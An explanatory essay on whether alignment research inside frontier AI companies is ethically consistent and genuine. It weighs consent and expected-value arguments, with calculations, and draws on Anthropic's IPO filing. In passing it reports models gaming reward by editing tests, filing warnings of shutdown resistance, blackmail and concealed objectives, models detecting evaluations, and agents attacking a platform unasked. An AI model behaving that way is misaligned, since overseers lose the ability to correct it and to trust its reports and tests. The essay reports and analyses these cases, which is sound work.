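# Alignment research during AI development: whether it is ethically consistent, and whether corporate alignment teams are genuine

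## What alignment teams do and what is disputed

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. Alignment research aims to produce, measure or verify that property. Researchers distinguish it from capabilities work, which concerns what a system can do, regardless of its aims. Much alignment research happens at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Leaders of several of those companies also say that AI could cause a catastrophe, which in this debate means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Their companies pay teams to reduce that risk while continuing to develop AI.

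Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest case. The opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must file before it first sells stock to the public, give the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Later in the filing, the company tells investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the concern exists within the organisation too, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic tries to mitigate such risks but gives no assurance that it will succeed, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 and went public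 on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call it the largest public offering ever in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But companies going public commonly list every danger they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), and a company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue over it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that existential risk comes up only briefly and that the company plays the danger down.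 The filing still puts the warning on record with investors the company was asking to fund more of the work.

Max Tegmark is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), he says that Anthropic's leaders warn in public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing towards it in private. The "in private" is a little unfair, because Anthropic told investors about the plan openly. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic claims that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. The founders answer the charge of contradiction in their letter to shareholders, where they say they started the company in large part to help the world get AI's benefits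 and avoid its dangers.

### One model, from pre-training to release

An alignment team is a group inside a frontier developer whose stated job is alignment research or testing models for misalignment. The definition of alignment above is narrower than some others, such as the one in Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, where alignment means building AIs that share human beliefs and values. Under the narrower definition, a model that helps a criminal write malware isn't misaligned, because it is behaving as its user intends. Developers classify this as misuse, and security and policy staff do much of the work to prevent it. Alignment teams are mainly concerned with models doing things nobody asked for.

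Their work is easiest to follow by taking a single large language model through its life.

In pre-training, engineers show the model an enormous quantity of text, cut into tokens (words and pieces of words), and adjust its internal parameters θ to reduce the quantity

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token xₜ after seeing the tokens before it. A lower L means better prediction. Nothing in the formula refers to what anybody wants, and the resulting model will continue a medical textbook or a racist rant with equal facility. The alignment team has less to do here than later on. Its members may advise on which text to leave out, study how the choice of text carries over into later behaviour, and test snapshots of the half-trained model.

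Post-training turns this predictor into something that answers questions and carries out tasks. Engineers first train it on examples of good responses. In one common method, people (or other models) then compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns a score r that fits their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores well above B, the formula predicts that nearly everyone will choose A. The engineers then adjust the original model so that the average r of its responses is high after subtracting a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. They also reward it for succeeding at tasks a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

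Much of the alignment team's hands-on work happens during post-training. Its members help specify how the model should behave, design the comparisons, and look for reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. For example, a model might edit the tests so that its faulty program passes. This problem is inherent in the method because the score r estimates what raters approve of, and raters can judge only what they see. Post-training also turns the model into a product people will pay for, so alignment and capabilities staff often use the same techniques on the same model.

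The team then tests the model by putting it into contrived situations and recording what it does. For example, they might give it access to a company's email account and let it discover that the company plans to replace it. CBS News notes that Anthropic tells its investors that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, and these are among the behaviours the tests look for. Other researchers look inside the network for the computations behind a given answer, or read the reasoning that the model writes out before acting. Others measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers. A frontier safety policy, the company's published rules on which dangers require which safeguards, is meant to guide decisions based on the results.

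A model may behave well in these tests because it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic concedes a version of this problem. In the passage Nolan quotes, the company says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result." OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, raised concern about how hard it is to monitor for misaligned behaviour, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Mint reports that Anthropic also tells investors that models may develop too quickly for it to evaluate, safeguard or align them adequately.

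A company's own staff use a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage, between containing models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. It calls for alignment tests and close monitoring at this stage. Such checks are easier to justify now than they were a few years ago. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, and Anthropic says its models increasingly do its research too, including safety research. The alignment team therefore depends in part on the kind of system it is trying to check. Anthropic acknowledges in a filing that misaligned behaviour inside the company could undermine the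 research and carry flaws into future models.

At release, the team typically contributes its findings to the system card, a public report published with the model. Afterwards, its members help investigate incidents and apply what they learn to the next model, which may already be in training. Executives decide whether to release a model. One dispute is over how much the team's findings influence that decision.

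### Where the teams came from

DeepMind and OpenAI both had small safety groups in the late 2010s. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to do the research needed for safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also made the unusual pledge that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building such a system first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also committed to being at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, arguing that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It gave a research reason in a later post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, saying that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Euronews (2026) reported that by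 April 2026 OpenAI's stated principles no longer included the promise to stop competing and help.

Amodei and other former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Mint, he had left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction and its approach to safety. Anthropic made safety central to its identity while also training frontier models, so two companies now followed the arrangement in OpenAI's Charter, in which a leading developer also does safety research. Dedicated safety teams grew along with the companies, but not steadily. OpenAI announced a large "Superalignment" team in July 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

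### Permissible, and genuine

Arguments about alignment research tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether it is ethically permissible to do this research while AI development continues. The second is whether existing corporate alignment teams are genuine.

Executives and researchers face different ethical choices. An executive decides whether to train the next model, while a researcher decides whether to help make that model safer, knowing that it will probably exist either way. It might be wrong for the executive to proceed but right for the researcher to help, or both might be wrong. Being sincere doesn't make either choice right, since a person can sincerely believe in a danger and still do wrong by contributing to it. Conversely, a company that only wants a good reputation can still fund research that the world badly needs.

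"Genuine" is a slippery word here, because people use it for at least three properties of a team:

- The researchers believe in the risk they say they are working on.
- Their work reduces that risk.
- The team can change what the company does, for instance by getting it to delay a release or spend money on a safeguard.

Evidence that people sincerely believe in the risks of AI includes what they said before there was money in saying it, and what they give up. Sean Goedecke, a blogger who has long followed the field from its fringes, notes that by 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was already publishing on how superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. The subject looked like science fiction then, and Goedecke thinks such people have earned the right to be taken as sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote "This is not a marketing stunt"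 in a post that Mok (2026) reproduces in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. This is decent evidence about the sincerity of a community of researchers, but much weaker evidence about any particular executive, or about people who joined once the salaries were high.

Whether alignment work reduces risk is a technical question that doesn't depend on the team's sincerity. A dedicated team may spend years on a test that becomes unreliable because the next generation of models can detect it.

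At Anthropic, the founders' stock carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect a majority of the board. Other employees get stock that carries votes only on a limited set of matters. An alignment researcher who wants to stop a release must therefore rely mostly on persuasion, the company's published policy, or the threat of leaving. That threat may have some influence. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin says that many staff want to do the right thing and that companies fear losing people who decide they work for the bad guys.

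A team can easily have one of the three properties without the others. The essay *Safetywashing* uses its title to mean presenting a company or project as safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is, by analogy with greenwashing. One of its examples is the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels, when the hotel may care mostly about its utility bill. The essay suggests that the signs probably still help the environment a little, and that some of the people who put them up might earnestly care. An alignment team could likewise do some good even if the people above it have mixed motives. Its members could also be honest and frightened but write reports that nobody acts on.

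The ethical question is linked to the question of whether alignment teams are genuine. People who defend working inside a developer usually argue that the work lowers the risk. If it doesn't, that defence fails, however sincere the team is.

### Who holds which position

People who agree about alignment teams may disagree about how dangerous AI is. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised shortly before Anthropic's public offering, accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges. Its signatories include the heads of organisations that want AI development paused and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI under the name Beff Jezos. Someone can think Anthropic's image is misleading because the danger is real and the company is reckless, or because the danger is mostly exaggerated.

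The main positions are these:

- Advocates of a stop want frontier developers to cease making more capable models, most of them through a law or treaty that binds every leading developer at once. PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on alignment long before the current companies existed, belong here.
- People who work inside the developers to reduce risk expect somebody to build very powerful AI regardless, and want careful people close to it when that happens. Some add that the most responsible developer should stay in the lead, the alternative that Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* sets against persuading developers to stop. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined OpenAI in 2026 while warning, in words Goedecke quotes, of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near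 term".
- Researchers who work only outside think alignment research worth doing but will not do it for a frontier developer. They work in universities, nonprofits or government institutes, so that neither their labour nor their good name helps a company race.
- Critics who regard talk of catastrophe as marketing believe that the companies use it to raise their share prices, to draw attention to themselves or to bring about regulation that suits them. They tend to see alignment teams as part of the same campaign.
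- Those who think the danger exaggerated need not accuse anyone of lying. Goedecke, for all his defence of the believers, calls himself conflicted and finds that the idea "does just seem too silly to credit". Someone of this view can still welcome an alignment team as ordinary quality control, since a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product whether or not it could ever kill anyone.

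## Whether believing in catastrophe requires stopping

Critics who say that frontier developers would stop if they really feared a catastrophe may mean that the fear is insincere, that nobody has the right to impose such a danger on other people, or that the danger outweighs the benefits of building now. Answering one of these arguments does not necessarily answer the others. "Stop" can also mean different things. A researcher can quit, a company can halt development regardless of what its rivals do (a unilateral stop), or all the leading developers can halt together, by agreement or law (a coordinated stop).

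### The argument from behaviour

1. Anyone who believed that their work might well kill everyone would stop doing it.
2. The people at frontier developers have not stopped.
3. Therefore they do not believe it.

Goedecke has encountered a more violent version of the argument, in which people who really believed in catastrophe would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. The argument is logically valid, so anyone who thinks the belief is sincere has to reject one of its premises.

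Premise 2 is false of some people. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off much of the recent argument, spent three years on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so his job was to help build the models rather than align them. He left on 8 September after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still holds equity in OpenAI, but he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, his complaint is that the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure it operates under.

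The people who agreed with Coxon and stayed are a better test of the argument. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to get one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces his post.

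Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a thread, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. He writes that existing methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour, but nothing can robustly align it. The plan, insofar as there is one, is to make models good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

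Telling customers and future shareholders that there is no plan would be odd marketing. Still, many people read Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, according to Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and no single post can rule out the second reading. Marks is also describing other people's beliefs, and outsiders can't check Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private than in the press. Axios's reporters provide some corroboration, having talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly frightened.

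Estimates of around 10% are not unique to Anthropic. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the second number should not be higher than the first, and the answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, once gave his estimate as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Plenty of serious researchers put the chance far lower, and The Next Web rightly observes that subjective probabilities about unprecedented events aren't measurements. But the argument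 from behaviour is about whether people sincerely hold these beliefs, which they can do even if their estimates are badly calibrated.

That leaves premise 1, which is a generalisation about human psychology. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think the builders' fear is justified but that they are badly wrong to build. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest several reasons why the builders carry on.

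Incentives partly explain why people who fear a catastrophe keep working on AI. A researcher who leaves OpenAI gives up a six- or seven-figure salary and barely reduces the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think cynics make too much of this, but they find some truth in it. They quote Elon Musk, who runs xAI, saying in 2025 that AI was coming whether or not he took part, and that even if it turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it.

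Another explanation is habit. Structural engineers generally aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over a bridge's first fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to anaesthetists, who for more than two decades lost between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 cases and thought this respectable by the standards of surgery. A simple set of monitoring rules later cut the rate about a hundredfold. The anaesthetists had studied their death rate extensively, but they were slow to reduce it because they had got used to it.

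Optimism is also part of the explanation. Company founders tend to overestimate their chances, and founders of AI companies often have an appealing idea about why alignment won't be so hard. People who weren't convinced by any such idea mostly didn't start AI companies, so the people now in charge aren't a random sample of those who had heard the arguments.

Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some executives say they believe in the danger but do not expect it the way one expects traffic when crossing a road. If so, the critics are partly right, because the executives' behaviour does show that they do not fully believe, though this does not make them liars. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are guessing, and they have been on the other side of this dispute for years, but they do know some of the people involved. They recount in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* that, before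 OpenAI existed, they told Musk and Sam Altman, now its chief executive, that founding it was foolish.

Coxon gives a different explanation for each of his two employers. In the thread that Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes, he writes that many at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but feel they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. Marks also cites the belief in a race against less responsible developers, along with commercial incentives. Someone who holds that belief can put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and keep building without being inconsistent. But whether the belief justifies continuing to build depends on what would happen if a careful company dropped out.

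A purely selfish person could also consistently believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and keep building it. Binder (2021) finds in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that actors who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger AI risks than humanity should. A sixty-year-old executive who expects to die of old age in twenty-five years, and who thinks AI could cure ageing, may take a gamble that would be a poor one for his grandchildren.

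So premise 1 is false as a general rule, and the argument doesn't show that the fear is insincere. Even if it did, critics would need a moral premise to establish a duty to stop.

### The argument from consent

1. It is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people who have not agreed to it.
2. Developing more capable models imposes such a risk on everyone.
3. Most people have not agreed.
4. Therefore it is wrong to develop more capable models.

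The title of the writer Cal Newport's reply to Hubinger, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, reflects roughly this intuition.

Everybody imposes some risk of death on strangers. Drivers do it on every trip, and so do airlines whose planes pass over houses. If every such risk needed the consent of everyone who bore it, people could do very little. This is why premise 1 needs the word "serious". Road accidents kill roughly 1 in 8,500 Americans a year, while a 10% chance of extinction within a decade comes to about 1% a year, or some ninety times as much.

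Driving is tolerable without individual consent partly because the risk is small, but also because most people who bear it benefit from the roads, the law restricts how others may drive, voters can change the law, and courts can order careless drivers to pay compensation. AI development falls short on most of these conditions. Its benefits might eventually reach nearly everyone, especially if they include cures for common diseases. But people outside the companies have little say over how much risk the companies take, and no court could compensate anyone for human extinction. Premise 1 could be narrowed to require consent unless a risk is small, comes from a widely beneficial activity, and is governed by rules that the people bearing it can change. Under this version, driving is acceptable without individual consent, but a 10% gamble is still wrong.

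At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, the Speaker, Julie Menin, asked company executives to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was "remotely acceptable". Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Menin also quoted Altman's recent remark that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits, and asked why the public should accept that trade. If Dwyer's standard applies to OpenAI's training runs, the company can continue only if its leaders think that the chance is well below 1%, or that their work adds almost nothing to it. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest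 threat to humanity's continued existence, so the first belief would be a considerable change from his view then.

Companies may dispute premise 2 in the second of those ways, because any single model accounts for only part of the danger and other developers would keep training theirs if one company stopped.

Consent is harder to define. Eight billion people will never all agree, and a rule that required them to would give each one a veto. People who use a chatbot or buy shares in the company that makes it haven't thereby agreed to a risk of extinction. The most plausible substitute is authorisation by governments that answer to the people at risk. But the US Congress can't consent on behalf of Indonesians, and nobody can consent on behalf of people who aren't born yet. Executives from several developers have asked for a US-led global body to set safety standards, Dugan reports, and the US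 government has dismissed calls for global governance. So no existing institution could give consent, even if most people favoured it. This makes the requirement for consent hard to meet, but it doesn't give companies permission to proceed without it.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. It also makes "strong public buy-in", a form of consent, a condition for lifting the prohibition. Its best-known scientific signatories, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not work for frontier developers. Hinton had left Google in 2023, partly to speak freely about the risks. At least one member of OpenAI's technical staff signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,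 Meta and xAI did not.

Insiders have been more willing to sign something weaker. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Marks signed that letter. Because the letter was a call for the means to slow down, not the ban proposed in the 2025 statement, the larger number of inside signatures is not evidence that insiders had come to support prohibition. Some may simply have been more alarmed by then.

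One good reply to the consent argument is that stopping AI development has victims too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Those people did not consent to a delay either. Bostrom compares developing AI to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease that would otherwise be fatal, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

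But heart surgery is permissible because the patient agrees to it. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient because they judged the odds favourable would be committing a crime. Bostrom himself observes that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and a single launch would decide the matter for all of them. On many moral views, killing someone also differs from failing to provide a cure that doesn't exist yet. The difference is less clear when a government forbids others to develop the cure.

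The consent argument is therefore strongest against a private company that makes the decision alone. Coxon objects to this when he calls the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat. The argument gives no reason to oppose a risky project that the public had knowingly approved. Anyone who thinks such a project would still be wrong must have another reason, most likely the size of the risk.

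### The argument from expected value

1. People should choose the option with the best expected outcome for everyone whose interests count.
2. Building now carries some risk of killing everyone, and waiting would lower that risk.
3. The expected lives saved by lowering the risk outnumber the lives lost while waiting.
4. Therefore developers should wait.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and simple arithmetic shows what it requires. Take assumptions that favour building. Only people now alive count, and a successful launch would end ordinary mortality on the day it happened. Deaths at the rate Bostrom quotes come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population, so a five-year delay would cost about 3.75% of living people their chance to benefit. If the risk of launching today is 10%, each person has on average a 90% chance of coming through. If the launch happens in five years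 with a risk of p, the chance is (1 − 0.0375)(1 − p). Waiting is better when

(1 − 0.0375)(1 − p) > 0.90,

which means that p must be below about 6.5%. Safety researchers would have to remove roughly a third of the danger in five years, or a little over 8% of what remained each year.

The same calculation for other delays and other starting risks gives the level below which the risk would have to fall:

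| Delay | Risk now 10% | Risk now 25% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.3% | 24.4% | 49.6% |
| 5 years | 6.5% | 22.1% | 48.1% |
| 10 years | 2.7% | 18.9% | 45.9% |

The first two columns of figures match the ends of Amodei's range. The last column is close to the view of Coxon, who told the New York hearing that humanity was more likely than not to lose control to AI on the current path. At a risk of 50%, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the danger by just two percentage points. At 10%, a long delay is much harder to justify, and one of more than about thirteen years could not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe, because more than a tenth of the people now alive would die in the meantime.

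Bostrom's paper is the most developed treatment of this question, and it is considerably more favourable to building. He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without it and would have about 1,400 with it, which is the life expectancy if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97%. The limit is this high almost entirely because of the assumed 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33%. The 97% figure also doesn't bear on whether to wait five years, because it comes from a comparison with never building at all.

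When Bostrom considers timing, he assumes that before superintelligence people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which would give them an average of 40 years left to live. At that rate about 12% of people die within five years, so with a starting risk of 10% no amount of safety progress can make a five-year delay worthwhile. The real figure for the next five years is far lower, because most people alive today are not old. A constant rate of 2.5% therefore overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of more than three. The rate of 0.75% would understate deaths over longer periods, since today's population would age, but it is much more accurate for a delay of a few years.

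Some of Bostrom's findings don't depend on that choice of rate. Very slow safety progress favours launching early, because waiting reduces the risk only a little, and so does very fast progress, because a short wait is enough. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for superintelligence is therefore a reason to think the risk is high, and also a reason to doubt that five more years of similar work would lower it much. Bostrom also finds that the best time to pause is usually late, once a system capable enough to be dangerous exists and researchers can examine it. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his models that pause typically lasts months or a few years. Discounting future years by itself favours waiting longer, and so does aversion to risk. Assuming that life after superintelligence would be much better than life now usually favours launching sooner.

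In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, however, says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. In the online discussion of the paper, he writes that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

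That assumption matters more than any of the others. Let F be the total weight of all future people, compared with everyone now alive. A five-year delay costs some of the living their chance at a longer life, but it takes almost nothing from people who will be born in a thousand years. Extinction costs both groups everything. Waiting is now better when

(1 − p)(0.9625 + F) > 0.90 × (1 + F).

With F = 0, the risk must fall from 10% to 6.5%, as before. If future people together count as much as those now living (F = 1), it only has to fall to 8.3%. At F = 9 the threshold is 9.7%, and at F = 99 it is 9.97%. Someone who thinks that humanity could last a million years, and that those future lives matter, should accept a five-year delay for almost any reduction in the risk. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that, from this point of view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction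 less likely.

Some philosophers reply that people who never come to exist lose nothing, in which case F should be close to zero. Even if one rejects that reply, waiting has to be reasonably safe. If other causes carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, five years of waiting would have to reduce the AI risk by about half a percentage point to make up for it. A badly run pause could also add to the danger, for instance by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or by letting hardware accumulate until capability jumps suddenly.

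### Who would have to stop

These calculations assume a five-year delay for the whole world, which no individual can bring about by resigning. A departure might still matter by drawing attention to the danger, as Coxon's did, or by depriving a company of someone it needs. The consent argument applies more directly to individuals, since a person who trains more capable models helps impose the risk. It applies less clearly to someone who reduces the danger by testing models for misalignment. Coxon considered moving to a safety role but told an interviewer that even this "felt like being complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon*.

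For a company, the consent argument supports a unilateral stop. A company that has no right to endanger people can stop doing so whatever its rivals decide, just as a factory shouldn't poison a river even if another factory upstream does. The expected-value argument gives weaker support, because a company that stops for good while others continue delays superintelligence by at most the length of its lead, not by five years. Bostrom thinks that a front-runner could sensibly use its lead to take extra precautions, but notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months. Even a small reduction in risk could justify a three-month wait, though. About 0.19% of people would die in that time, so lowering a 10% risk to 9.8% would be enough.

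The expected-value argument supports a coordinated stop better than any other kind, provided that the risk is high enough, the participants use the time for safety work, and developers don't cheat. Most of the frightened insiders also ask for a coordinated stop. In his thread, Coxon mentions "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" as one of the costly steps that might be needed to prevent a global race. He was milder at the New York hearing, where he said there might have to be some kind of slowdown at the frontier, according to News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). Marks writes that many staff desperately want to slow down. Anthropic has proposed a mechanism for the leading developers to slow or pause training together, according to a summary from Fudan University.

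Bostrom has reservations about this version too, because governments might exempt their militaries, a temporary ban could become permanent, and strict enforcement might require an alarming degree of state control. The consent argument doesn't settle the matter either, because a treaty that delayed cures for everyone would need some public authority behind it, just as the decision to build does.

A company can consistently ask for a coordinated stop while continuing to build, just as a country can want mutual disarmament and keep its weapons until it gets it. The position is also very convenient for a company, since it requires no sacrifice until the others agree. David Krueger, an AI researcher who worked in the field before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, gave a Canadian parliamentary committee a fairly charitable account of the companies' leaders, recorded on openparliament.ca. He thinks they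 may sometimes exaggerate the danger to promote their products, but that they are desperate, frightened of what they expect to build within a few years, and would like something to step in and defuse the race. He said they generally don't believe this is possible.

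## Whether a careful company should keep building because others will

Company leaders who fear AI but keep building it usually argue that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not theirs does. The outcome is more likely to be good, they say, if a careful company is at or near the front, because its own models will be safer and rivals will copy some of its methods and rules. They conclude that a careful company should keep building, since dropping out would give up both advantages without stopping anyone else from building powerful AI.

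In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic on the theory that the world would face less risk with the company than without it. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, attracts staff who care about responsible practices, and tells the public about the risks. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

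Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, made a similar case in an interview with Wiblin that July. He thinks a competitive frontier company can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt, test policies that regulators could later require, and gather evidence about what advanced models can do. He compares this with the campaign for cage-free eggs, which Open Philanthropy funded. Campaigners got pledges from grocers and fast-food companies far more easily than they could have got laws, because the change was cheap, and he guesses that companies have kept at least half of those pledges. The aim was only to make the situation better. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company, so he isn't disinterested. But when asked to rate how well humanity is handling AI on a scale of 0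 to 10, he said probably close to 0.

### What taking part adds and subtracts

Whether the argument works depends on several quantities that its defenders rarely separate. The change in the risk of catastrophe when a company takes part is roughly

Δ = a − s(r_o − r_c) − n.

Here a is the risk the careful company adds by speeding everyone up. The risk is r_o if another company leads when AI first becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and r_c if the careful company leads. Taking part raises the careful company's chance of leading by s, and it lowers the risk by a further n through the norms the company sets and the research it shares. If Δ is negative, the world is safer if the company takes part.

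Suppose, for illustration, that r_o is 20%, r_c is 15%, s is 0.25 and n is half a percentage point. The company's chance of leading then reduces risk by 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 points, and its effect on norms and research reduces it by another 0.5. If the company adds 1 point by speeding up the field, Δ = 1 − 1.25 − 0.5 = −0.75, and it should stay. If it adds 3 points, Δ = 3 − 1.25 − 0.5 = +1.25, and everyone would be safer without it.

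The evidence is best for s. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (September 2026), the blogger Alberto judged that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated frontier progress and that others would struggle to catch up. A company in that position has a decent chance of leading when it matters, though it can quickly lose a small lead.

There is also some evidence for n. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. When Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access like that of employees), Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. So rivals do sometimes copy a responsible practice, but nobody has a figure for how much risk the copying removes.

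The gap between r_o and r_c is much harder to estimate. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns against dismissing this as one company's failure, because similar incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He adds that these other incidents were less severe, which is some evidence of a gap, but a handful of accidents can't show how large it is. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. If no other company has one either, the most careful developer may face nearly the same risk as the others. If the gap in the example were 1 point instead of 5, taking part would remove only 0.75 points of risk, and even the lower value of a would outweigh that.

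Nobody has measured how much a careful company speeds up AI development by taking part in it. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Karnofsky told Wiblin that AI progress would slow if Anthropic dropped out, mainly because fewer people would be working on it. If everyone who shares his fears stayed out of AI companies, he would expect only a slight slowing, since the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent.

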